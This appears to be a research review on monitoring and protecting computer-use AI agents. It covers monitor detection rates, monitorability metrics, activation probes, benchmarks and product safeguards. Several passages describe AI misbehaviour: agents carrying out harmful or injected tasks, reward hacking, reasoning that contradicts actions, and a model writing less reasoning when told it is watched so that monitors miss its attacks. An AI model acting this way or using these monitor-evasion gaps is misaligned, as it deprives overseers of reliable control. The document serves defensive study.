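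The CUAHarm results can't show whether modular agents are riskier than end-to-end ones, because none of the agents tested is modular. Tian and colleagues call UI-TARS-1.5 an agentic framework, with scaffolding for planning, memory and tools, and conclude that such frameworks amplify the risk of misuse. But its developers present UI-TARS as a native, single-model agent, and the other nine agents also send each observation to a single model and run what it returns. The gap between 42% and 28% is between a model trained to operate screens and general models that mostly struggled to do so. Two of the general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still completed more harmful tasks on the screen than UI-TARS-1.5.

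### How much the reasoning text helped

Tian and colleagues then had four models monitor the terminal agents. Each monitor judged the run at every step, and a task counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at least once. The monitor saw only the agent's actions in one version, while in the other it also saw the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning, a short reflection that the scaffold prompted the agent to write before each command. The table averages each monitor's results over the nine agents.

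| Monitor | Detected from actions only | Detected with instruction and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 72% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 81% |
| Average | 65% | 77% |

With the same information, the monitors detected 94% of the common malicious prompts. A single reply is easier to judge than a series of commands, each of which may look ordinary.

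The 77% is a detection rate, although Tian and colleagues call it average monitoring accuracy. Every task was malicious, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. They report no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how useful these monitors would be on ordinary work.

The 12-point gain is also weaker evidence about the reasoning text than it seems. The monitors that read the reasoning also received the instruction, and CUAHarm's instructions often reveal the purpose. One begins by telling the agent to transfer image files "stealthily". The two versions also covered different tasks. For the version without reasoning, Tian and colleagues excluded every task that the agent refused immediately, because there were no actions to judge. With GPT-5 as the agent, 23 of the 52 tasks remained.

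Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 each refused at most one task, which allows a nearly like-for-like comparison. Average detection across the three rose only from 72% to 74%, and for Mistral it fell from 69% to 65%. But Llama 3.3 70B refused just five tasks, and detection rose from 64% to 77%. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the agent.

In individual runs, the agent's reasoning sometimes helped the monitor and sometimes misled it. In the image-transfer task, the commands only created a folder and copied pictures into it, which could have been a backup. The monitor caught the problem only when it could read in the reasoning that the agent meant to do this stealthily. In another task, the user wanted to overheat the processor until the computer shut down. A monitor that saw only the commands flagged them, but when it also had the reasoning, it classified the task as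 a legitimate stress test requested by the user.

Tian and colleagues also tried hierarchical summaries, in which a model summarises each interaction and then writes a report on the overall pattern. This improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain when the monitor was Claude 4 Sonnet than when it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They show this result only for runs by a Claude 4 Sonnet agent. The report can't be written until the run is over, so this method suits an audit better than a check that must stop an action.

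All these agents and monitors are several generations old. The test also covers only misuse. In those cases, the agent's reasoning may repeat the user's request, and a check on the instruction could have caught the problem before the first command. Reasoning text would be more valuable if it revealed something the instruction didn't, such as an agent's mistake or the influence of a malicious page.

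### When the text and the action disagree

*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes three failures by computer-use agents, each of which would affect a monitor differently. One agent, running on GPT-4.1, reasoned correctly that uploading sensitive files to a public space would violate privacy, and then uploaded them. A monitor that read only the reasoning might have judged the agent safe. Another, on DeepSeek-R1, wrote about coordinates, keyboard shortcuts and code for moving the mouse, and never considered whether it should do the task. Its reasoning probably described its work accurately but contained no warning for a monitor to detect. A third, on Claude Opus 4, noted that the user wasn't a U.S. citizen but decided in the same reasoning to choose the U.S. option anyway. A monitor could have acted on this reasoning because it contained both the concern and the decision to ignore it.

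These examples don't establish how often such cases occur, but the first is enough to show that a monitor should compare the reasoning with the action instead of relying on the reasoning alone.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) turns this into a definition. A phone agent's step is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Evidence groundedness: the response depends strictly on the screen and the instruction.
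- Internal consistency: the action matches the intention in the reasoning.

An agent that clicks a button hidden behind a pop-up fails the first condition, and the agent that uploaded the files failed the second. A faithful agent should go back or stop when the evidence is missing or contradictory.

Training an agent to do this is difficult. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same step several times and learns from how each attempt's reward differs from the group's average. For actions such as pressing Back or ending the task, the rewards are often nearly the same, so the model learns little about which attempt was faithful.

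Faithful reasoning can still lead to harm. Suppose the agent reads the doctored Larkfield invoice, writes "I will enter the account number shown on the invoice", and enters it. The action depends on the screen and matches the reasoning, so the step meets both conditions, but the money goes to the attacker. Detecting this would again require the company's supplier records. The agent's reasoning might help if it mentioned that the bank details had changed, because a monitor could treat that as a reason to look further.

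An agent's reasoning can also be correct when its click is wrong. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the failures of screen agents by stage: planning, perceiving the screen, finding operations that aren't yet visible, and execution. It counts a failure as an execution error only when the reasoning names the right target and the click misses it. The reasoning is therefore useful for diagnosis afterwards, but at the moment of the click, a monitor that read only "I will click Save" would not detect that the pointer was on Delete.

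Training can weaken the connection between text and action too, since UI-TARS learned partly from thoughts that its developers had fitted to recorded actions.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect an agent's behaviour from what the agent exposes. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes one way to measure this, which comes from earlier work by Guan and colleagues. A model answers the same questions with and without an influence, such as a hint at the answer or an instruction to get the answer wrong, to show whether the influence changes its behaviour. A separate monitor then reads the model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decides whether the influence appears in it.

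*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores such tests by a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. The score is their product, so a monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a score of 0. CUAHarm gives its monitors' sensitivity, 77%, but not their specificity. If those monitors had wrongly flagged 10% of harmless tasks, they would have scored 0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69. If they had wrongly flagged 40%, they would have scored 0.46.

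These tests mostly use hints and suggestions in questions to influence the model. Web pages and pop-ups are different, so even a high-scoring model's reasoning might not mention an instruction planted on a website.

### Newer models reveal less

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compare monitors that receive different information about the same agent. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, describes three types: one receives the inputs and reasoning, one receives the inputs, actions and results, and a full-context monitor receives all of these. OpenAI uses the full-context type in production.

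In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, because the model rarely did so unprompted. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, the reasoning-only monitor detected every successful attack. When they mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed a substantial share of the attacks. Some of the successful attacks had no reasoning text. The full-context monitor still detected all of them.

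Other results for that monitor were less reassuring. Full-context monitorability was significantly lower for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models. This result favours placing checks at the proposed action.

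The AI Security Institute measured two abilities that could help a model avoid a monitor. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning. Astra succeeded about half the time on competition mathematics problems rated at 30.9 minutes of work, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The second ability is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning should look like. Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. The institute ran out of time to test agents, and it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

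A model that can solve a competition problem without writing down its reasoning can probably also choose most clicks that way, since pressing a Pay button takes far less thought. However, OpenAI found that the full-context monitor always noticed when Astra had to solve a difficult mathematics problem in secret during a coding task. A harmful plan that requires long reasoning may therefore still show up in the text, but many harmful actions on a computer are simple and may not.

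Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. Part of the dispute concerns recurrent depth, a design that lets a network process its data repeatedly before producing a word, and so do more work without writing it out. Kahn (2026) reported experts' concerns about this design in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability is a large part of the cause, but argues that the drop is too large for capability alone to explain.

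In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. However, capability without written reasoning and controllability are both indirect measures of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship changed with the type of instruction and test.

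*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of less monitorable reasoning. Causes that others have suggested include training a model against a monitor and accidentally letting graders see its reasoning. For a computer-use agent, a reward based only on the final state of the screen might be misspecified in this sense if the agent can reach that state by a route the developer didn't want.

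A company that builds a modular agent from rented models cannot control any of this training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish five indicators, which cover outsiders' access to the reasoning and relevant facts about the architecture, how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect problems when they can read it, and how much reading it improves the monitors' performance. Each indicator has been disclosed by at least one leading developer. Most of these disclosures rest on the developer's own tests, so the paper also recommends a cross-company audit by evaluators with deeper access.

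### The monitorability tax

A monitorability tax is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to keep a model easier to monitor. For example, a developer might choose a weaker model that writes out more of its reasoning, have a model reason at greater length than the task requires, or reject an efficient architecture because it does more of its work without writing it out.

Astra's results show why longer reasoning can help a monitor. In one test, the model had a secret instruction to escape a sandbox while doing ordinary coding. It evaded the reasoning-only monitor most easily at low reasoning effort. At higher effort, it wrote more and was more likely to mention the secret task. OpenAI suggests that extra text gives the model more chances to reveal the task by mistake.

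Extra reasoning would add up quickly for a computer-use agent because it reasons before every action. If a developer required 300 extra tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before each of 50 clicks, the agent would write 15,000 more tokens per task, and the user would have to wait for them. The benefit is also uncertain on easy steps, where a model may have little to add beyond "I will click Next".

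Running the monitor also takes compute. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, and it acknowledges a "significant compute cost" in its *Safety overview* (2026) but gives no figure.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether some property is present, such as an intention to cheat. One simple method starts with activations from examples that have the property (h₊) and examples that don't (h₋), and takes the difference between the averages:

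v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

This gives a direction v in the space of activations. For a new activation h, the probe computes v · h, which measures how far h extends along v, and flags h if the result exceeds a threshold.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) used this method to find a signal for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, derived the signal from simple synthetic code examples. To check what the signal represented, researchers there looked for internet text that activated it strongly. They found passages about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests, and about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image.

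They then studied three open-weight models on three common agent benchmarks. Reward hacking occurred in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Their probes detected cases that monitors reading the reasoning had missed, and generalized well beyond their training data. This is good evidence that activations can contain information that the written reasoning leaves out. It is weaker evidence about failures on screens, since an agent that clicks the wrong button by mistake or believes a false invoice isn't trying to cheat. Probes for those cases would need to detect something else, such as doubt about a target or the influence of text from a page.

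A probe needs far less computation than a separate monitor model. A probe on d activations needs about 2d arithmetic operations per token, because the agent has already computed the activations. A monitor model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations for each token it reads. With illustrative values of d = 8,000 and N = 8 billion, the probe needs 16,000 operations per token and the monitor model needs 16 billion, a million times as many. A monitor model may also have to process screenshots, which takes more computation. Goodfire calls a second model "slow and prohibitively expensive" for monitoring at scale. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but these estimates and the delay that the action checker DeAction added to each step support the general point.

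A probe can also produce its score before the agent finishes writing its action, which leaves time to stop the action. However, the score gives auditors little information. A score of 0.93 next to a click shows that the probe raised an alarm, but not what the agent was about to do or why that was wrong.

### Monitoring in layers

OpenAI combines activation probes with slower methods. In September 2026, the Astra system card still listed activation monitoring among the alternatives the company was investigating. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an internal system with activation probes as its first layer. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a human response.

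Layers save money if each one examines only what the previous one flagged. With costs c₀, c₁ and c₂ per step, and with p₀ and p₁ as the shares passed on by the first two layers, the average cost per step is:

c₀ + p₀c₁ + p₀p₁c₂

If a probe passed 2% of steps to a checker that costs one cent per check, the checker would add only 0.02 cents per step on average. But the checker never receives a harmful step that the probe has missed. The first layer therefore needs high sensitivity, even if it raises many false alarms, which the later layers have to remove.

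A developer that owns the model and runs the scaffold can set up this monitoring fairly easily for an end-to-end agent. For modular agents, the necessary access may be spread across several companies. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent uses one company's model to decide the steps and another's to find things on the screen. The first company could probe its model while it decides to pay Larkfield, but would not learn where the click landed. The second would receive a request to find the Pay button, without the account number. Only the company that runs the framework would have both messages, and it couldn't read either model's activations.

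## Benchmarks taken by both kinds of agent

A developer might choose a modular agent because the messages between its parts give a monitor more to read. That choice could make the agent less capable or easier to attack. A public leaderboard measures capability for many entries of both designs, but there is much less evidence on harm and attacks.

### Scores on OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld, the desktop benchmark that Foerster and colleagues used to test isolated planning, has had a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified since July 2025. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced *OSWorld*, normally run each submitted agent themselves under the same settings before listing its score. They label every entry as a general model, a specialized model or an agentic framework. General models have broad abilities that include computer use, while specialized models are trained specifically for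 it. Both work end-to-end. An agentic framework organises one or more models into a workflow, often with a GPT model as the planner and another model for grounding.

The table shows each design's best result at four dates. It draws on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results up to 7 August 2026.

| Date | Best framework | Best single model | Framework's lead |
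|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | CoAct-1, 60.8% | Claude 4 Sonnet, 43.9% | 16.9 points |
| End of October 2025 | Agent S3 with ten attempts per task, 69.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | 7.0 points |
| 20 April 2026 | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% | Holo3, 80.4% | −2.1 points |
| Early August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | 4.2 points |

On these short tasks, the best frameworks have been at least as capable as the best single models, except briefly in spring 2026, but their large early lead has mostly gone. The current leading framework and leading single model both score well above the 72.36% that people achieved in the original study.

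The latest lead is 4.2 points, or about 15 of 361 tasks, and each leader ran the benchmark only once. Ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two leaders' scores vary as much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the lead is probably not just luck.

The scoring scripts are also sometimes wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 57 OSWorld-Verified runs that the scripts had marked as failures and found that 10 of the verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight of those runs, the agent had completed the task in a way the script didn't accept. The other two involved broken tasks, such as one that required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data. The share of wrong verdicts is probably higher among the failures of today's best agents, because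 even a better agent can't pass a broken task. The two leaders failed only about 35 and 51 tasks, so a few faulty scripts could noticeably change the gap between them.

### Step limits, code and repeated attempts

A bigger problem is that the entries differ in more than design. In August 2025, CoAct-1 scored 60.8% with up to 150 steps per task, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9% with 50. With 50 steps each, CoAct-1 led by 12.5 points. CoAct-1 could also write code. The best screen-only framework at the time, Agent S2.5 with OpenAI's o3, scored 54.2% in 50 steps, 10.3 points ahead of Claude. With equal step limits and no code, the lead over Claude is therefore more than a third smaller than the original 17 points, and the agents being compared still use different models.

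Changing the step limit alone can change a score by more than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

At the top of the current leaderboard, the two designs differ even more clearly in their access to code. Every framework that scored above 67.1% could run code, whereas the leading single models had only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The best framework without code was UiPath's Screen Agent, which scored 67.1% in December 2025 using Claude Opus 4.5. It scored well below Claude Fable 5, but it also used an older model, so the leaderboard has no recent framework without code to compare with the best single models.

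Repeated attempts also raised some frameworks' scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues raised Agent S3's score with GPT-5 from 62.6% to 69.9% by running each task ten times and having a judge pick the best attempt. The gain comes from the extra runs, and a developer could also run a single model ten times. The method needs ten separate copies of the computer, and the researchers warn that attempts can still interfere through shared services such as email and shopping carts. Ten attempts to pay the Larkfield invoice could therefore result in ten payments.

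The leaderboard's column for repeated attempts counts only full runs through a task. Entries using the GTA1 framework therefore count as single attempts, even though GTA1 proposes several candidate actions at each step and has a judge choose one.

Finally, the models often differ or are unknown. The leaderboard lists no model for the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, so readers can't tell from it how much of the agent's score comes from the framework.

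### The same model inside and outside a framework

A few entries allow a comparison with the model held constant. All the results below had a limit of 100 steps.

| Model | Alone | Framework | Inside the framework | Could run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% | Jedi-7B | 51.0% | No |
| o3 | 23.0% | Agent S2.5 | 56.0% | No |
| o3 | 23.0% | GTA1 | 53.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Pointer | 81.5% | Yes |

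The Jedi-7B pair is the cleanest comparison because both results date from July 2025, neither agent could run code, and the main addition was a small model that locates things on the screen. The score more than doubled, probably because o3 could decide what to do but was poor at turning the decision into coordinates. Agashe and colleagues built Agent S2 around the same idea.

The 9.4-point gain for Sonnet 4.6 is harder to interpret, because Pointer added the ability to run code and its result came ten weeks after the result for the model alone. Newer models also click accurately on their own, so a separate grounding model has fewer errors to correct.

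The choice of framework can matter as much as using one at all. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in Agent S3, 67.1% in UiPath's agent, 74.5% in Lenovo's HIPPO and 76.3% in VLAA-GUI, each with one attempt per task. That 10.3-point range is wider than the gain for Sonnet 4.6.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide the best evidence about individual parts, because they kept GPT-5 throughout and changed Agent S2 in stages.

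| Version | Success rate | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with its planner | 48.8% | 74 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without its planner | 57.9% | 41 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3, which adds a coding agent | 62.6% | 35 | 15 minutes |

The planner hurt this agent's performance, whereas a grounding model greatly improved o3's, so adding different modules can have opposite effects on capability. The planner result comes from one framework, Agent S2, and a planner that ran less often might reduce performance less.

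The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* removes a different confounder, access to tools, because all its agents can call software tools as well as click. With 50 steps, Agent S2.5 completed 49.5% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3%. The leaderboard doesn't name Agent S2.5's underlying model, so the difference may not be due to the framework.

### Longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a harder benchmark from the OSWorld team and collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email changes the requirements while it works. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but completes a task only if it passes all of them.

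The first results, from June 2026, covered only single models. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have since risen a lot. Steel.dev tracks newer results, including those of Sai, an agent from Simular, which also made Agent S2 and S3.

| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
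| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on a subset that works offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.31% | 31.43% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |

Simular describes Sai as neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit programs or rules. Sai has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but completes fewer tasks, so which ranks higher depends on the measure. Different companies ran the two agents, and Simular and Snorkel AI both helped create the benchmark. The tasks and grading also changed between the June and August releases.

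Step limits can also change conclusions here. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 with 150 steps, and 49.5% and 49.1% with 500 steps. Part of the gap at 150 steps arises because GPT-5.5 sends several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 sent one at a time in these runs. Step counts are similarly hard to compare if one step of a framework starts a separate agent that runs a series of scripts.

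With batched actions, a checker that received only the agent's own screenshots would have to judge the later actions in each batch from an outdated image. The scaffold could take extra screenshots, but this would use up some of the time that batching saves. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls over 103 steps with batching, or nearly five calls per new screenshot, and completed 20.6% of tasks, up from 18.5% without it.

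These single-model agents also did much of their work without clicking. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these routes and the screen. Across 216 runs, the two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. A checker that examines only buttons and forms would miss such actions, even in an end-to-end agent.

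Some tasks include tests for side effects. One agent uploaded a project with a secret key still in a file. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. The paper doesn't report the results of these tests for any framework, so it can't show whether a planner or a second model would have prevented the damage.

### Harm and attacks

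*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten single models on 492 risky tasks in virtual machines. The newest models were from the generation of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results are now historical. The danger came from the environment in 254 tasks, such as a phishing site, a pop-up or misleading text, and from the user in the rest. A model judged whether the agent intended the unsafe action, and fixed rules tested whether the agent completed it.

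For the environmental threats, average rates of unsafe intention ranged from 75% to 99%, depending on the type of threat. Average completion rates ranged from 21% for account fraud to 89% for misleading text. The researchers favoured tasks that often triggered the risk and made some risks easier to trigger, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

The same model can intend a harmful action far more often than it completes it. GPT-4.1 intended to click on pop-ups or advertisements in 96% of those tasks but completed the click in only 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet intended to click in 92% and completed the click in 84%. A comparison of designs that reported only completed harm could therefore mistake an agent's inability to complete a harmful action for caution, a problem that CUAHarm's screen results also showed.

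*Just Do It!?* measures a failure that needs no attacker. Its authors call it blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing the user's goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, with 30 for each of three patterns:

- The agent ignores context, for example by posting a photo that shows someone's credit card.
- It guesses when the request is ambiguous. Asked to send a friend "some money" without an amount, GPT-4.1 transferred the entire balance of $2,350.
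- It pursues a contradictory or impossible goal, such as disabling the firewall to make a computer more secure.

The researchers tested nine models released by August 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On average, the agents showed this behaviour in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. An instruction to pause and reflect before each step reduced the rates to 61.4% and 27.3%. As with RiOSWorld, the rates are high partly because the researchers removed tasks that didn't reliably trigger the behaviour.

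All nine models ran in the same standard setup, without a framework. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to write fuller plans at the start, while Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and OpenAI's computer-use model planned as they went. The researchers found no consistent link between planning style and blind goal-directedness. They point out that the agent often sees the dangerous detail only when it opens a message or file, after making its initial plan. The comparison is between different models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding a planner to one model.

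Their results also suggest that a monitor would need to assess the context itself, whichever design the agent used. In 186 of 213 problematic runs (87%) by three of the models, the agent never recognised the problem, so a monitor that waited for it to express doubt would have had nothing to detect. The researchers' own judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time, but it read completed runs and had a written explanation of each task's hazard. The researchers leave open whether it would work while an agent is acting.

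OS-Harm, RedTeamCUA and VPI-Bench, three benchmarks from 2025, cover malicious requests or prompt injections. RedTeamCUA combines websites with an operating system, and VPI-Bench uses injections that the agent sees on the screen. Ning and colleagues used 50 of RedTeamCUA's attacks in their live test of DeAction, but all three of their agents were end-to-end, so the results can't be used to compare end-to-end and modular agents.

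Zingrillo and colleagues compared designs under attack and found that a plain dual-model agent did almost as badly as an ordinary one. But they wrote the attacks to exploit the dual-model agent's weakness, so the result doesn't show how the designs compare under ordinary injections.

### Why a framework may be no easier to check

A framework's place on a leaderboard says nothing about whether its parts receive different information or whether software enforces its plan. Agent S3 is a useful example because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe what each part receives. Its main agent reads the screen and can call a coding agent. On its kth round of work, the coding agent receives

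(I, oₜ, F₁, …, Fₖ₋₁)

where I is the user's instruction, oₜ is the current screen and each F is the output of an earlier round of code. If the doctored Larkfield invoice is open, the attacker's line is part of oₜ and reaches both agents. The code's output may contain more untrusted text from files it has read. Neither agent is in a position to give an independent opinion about the account number.

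The coding agent can write and run several scripts before it returns a short summary. A checker attached only to the main agent's actions would receive just the single call to the coding agent. To have the scripts checked, the developer has to attach another checker inside the coding agent's loop. Checking the summary instead would be a poor substitute, because a model writes it after the code has run.

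Handing work from one part to another also creates new kinds of failure. In some runs, the main agent didn't recognise changes that the coding agent had made and overwrote them by working through the screen. The judge that chose between attempts tended to favour runs with many visible clicks over runs in which code did everything in one step, because the code left a much shorter narrative. An auditor who relied on those narratives would also have less to read about the runs done in code, even though each step in them did more.

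Frameworks can still be easier to inspect if their parts exchange readable messages, but a high score is not evidence that they do. The designs with enforceable plans also do not lead the leaderboard, and isolating the planner usually makes the agent less capable.

### The missing experiment

None of these benchmarks changes only the agent's design while holding the model and the monitor fixed, and there may be no published experiment that does. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a similar comparison for capability, removing a planner and keeping the model, but their test had no attacks or safety monitor.

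*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) offers a good template from outside computer use. It compares one agent with several in customer-service tasks. A group of agents both divides the work and adds planning and review, so the study includes a stronger single agent that plans and reviews within one context. On each turn, this agent's first call quotes the relevant policy and drafts an action without being able to use tools. Its second call reviews the draft and acts.

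In one setting, the group did worse than this stronger single agent, which did not perform measurably worse than the plain one. The researchers attribute the group's lower performance to dividing the work, or to their planner not receiving the tool descriptions. They also outline, but haven't tested, a version in which a policy adviser could veto an order or a message to the customer.

For computer use, an experiment could run one model as a plain end-to-end agent, as an end-to-end agent that plans and reviews in one context, and as a modular agent with a separate planner. All three would have the same tasks, tools, step limit and token budget. Each would run with and without the same monitor, on ordinary tasks and under attack. The attacks should include some written for each design, because an attack that works against one may not work against another.

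Let R be the attack success rate. The extra protection that the monitor provides in the modular design is

Δ = (R_modular, no monitor − R_modular, monitor) − (R_end-to-end, no monitor − R_end-to-end, monitor)

Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against both designs without a monitor. With the monitor, they succeed 10% of the time against the modular agent and 20% against the end-to-end agent. Then Δ is 30 − 20 = 10 points in favour of the modular design.

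Detecting such a difference takes many runs. Ning and colleagues used 50 attacks for each agent. With 50 independent attacks in each condition, the standard error of Δ would be about 12 points, which is larger than the effect. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require nearly 600 attacks per condition. The results would also need to include false alarms and completed tasks, since a monitor can reduce successful attacks simply by stopping more work.

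In the first round, the monitor should receive only the user's request, the screen and the proposed action, which every arrangement can supply. In a second round, it could also receive the modular agent's plan and messages. Comparing the two rounds would show how much the extra information helps the monitor, separately from how the design affects the agent's behaviour.

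## Checks built into released products

No experiment has shown whether a modular agent is easier to protect than an end-to-end one, but the companies that release agents have still had to decide where to put their checks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made broadly similar choices. Their agents are mostly end-to-end, with one capable model reading the screen and deciding what to do. The safeguards around that model are modular and consist of separate models, fixed limits and approval prompts.

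### Claude Duet

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent that follows a user's connected apps, sends a short brief each morning, and keeps working on tasks after the user leaves. Anthropic released it as a research preview on October 21, 2026. Duet works through a browser and a computer in the cloud, and most of its checks apply to the actions it proposes.

*Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the checks in Claude Duet. Before Duet makes a payment, deletes information or sends a message that may be sensitive, the user receives an approval card showing the action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. The card is outside the model, so text on a web page can't approve the action. Payments and new accounts need approval every time, and background routines follow the same rules.

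A separate automated check judges whether each action matches what the user intended. It runs outside the model doing the task, to protect the check from instructions hidden in web pages. Anthropic reuses its auto mode classifier for this. The company developed that classifier for its coding agent, whose users were approving 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

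Three kinds of action remain forbidden even if the user approves them: trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, and accessing someone else's account. If the bookkeeper asked Duet to pay Larkfield Printing by bank transfer, the ban on moving money would probably stop the payment whether or not an attacker had altered the invoice, which is safe but prevents Duet from doing the job.

Duet could pay Larkfield if Larkfield accepted cards. *Claude Duet 的四道憑證防線，能搬回自家專案*, a post on a Taiwanese developer forum by the user 17802032796 (2026), describes how Duet pays through a wallet such as Stripe Link, which issues a single-use virtual card restricted to one merchant and one amount. A hijacked agent couldn't reuse that card elsewhere or spend more than the limit. The restriction wouldn't help if the false invoice had already supplied the wrong merchant. The intent check might also miss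 the error, because paying the merchant named on the invoice looks like what the bookkeeper requested. The approval card would show the merchant's name, but the bookkeeper would have to notice that it was wrong.

Another classifier checks outgoing messages and browser uploads. Duet must never share credentials, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even at the user's request. It can share health and financial details only with explicit consent, which can be part of the original instruction. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and resubmit it for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that, during the preview, the classifier may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

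Duet also works without receiving the user's passwords. The user types a password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to the cloud browser. For connected apps, the model handles only a placeholder, and a separate service inserts the real sign-in token when the request goes out. A page therefore can't trick the model into revealing a token, but it could still trick the model into using the token's access, for instance to forward an email. The checks on actions are still necessary for this reason.

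The browser runs on a separate virtual machine. The model can control it only through a fixed set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking and typing, and receives only page text and downloaded files. This limits the kinds of action the model can take, but not the effects a click can have.

Duet's browser also identifies itself to websites as an agent and uses published internet addresses, so a bank could record in its own log, which neither Duet nor Anthropic controls, that Duet had placed an order. Anthropic contacted some large sites before the launch so that they could choose to refuse Duet's requests.

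### OpenAI's agents, from Operator to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 with checks that depended on the user staying nearby. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as placing an order. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. According to Operator's system card, prompt injections misled the model in 62% of 31 test scenarios before training and other measures, and in 23% afterward. In a separate test, the monitor that watched Operator's screen missed one of 77 injection attempts.

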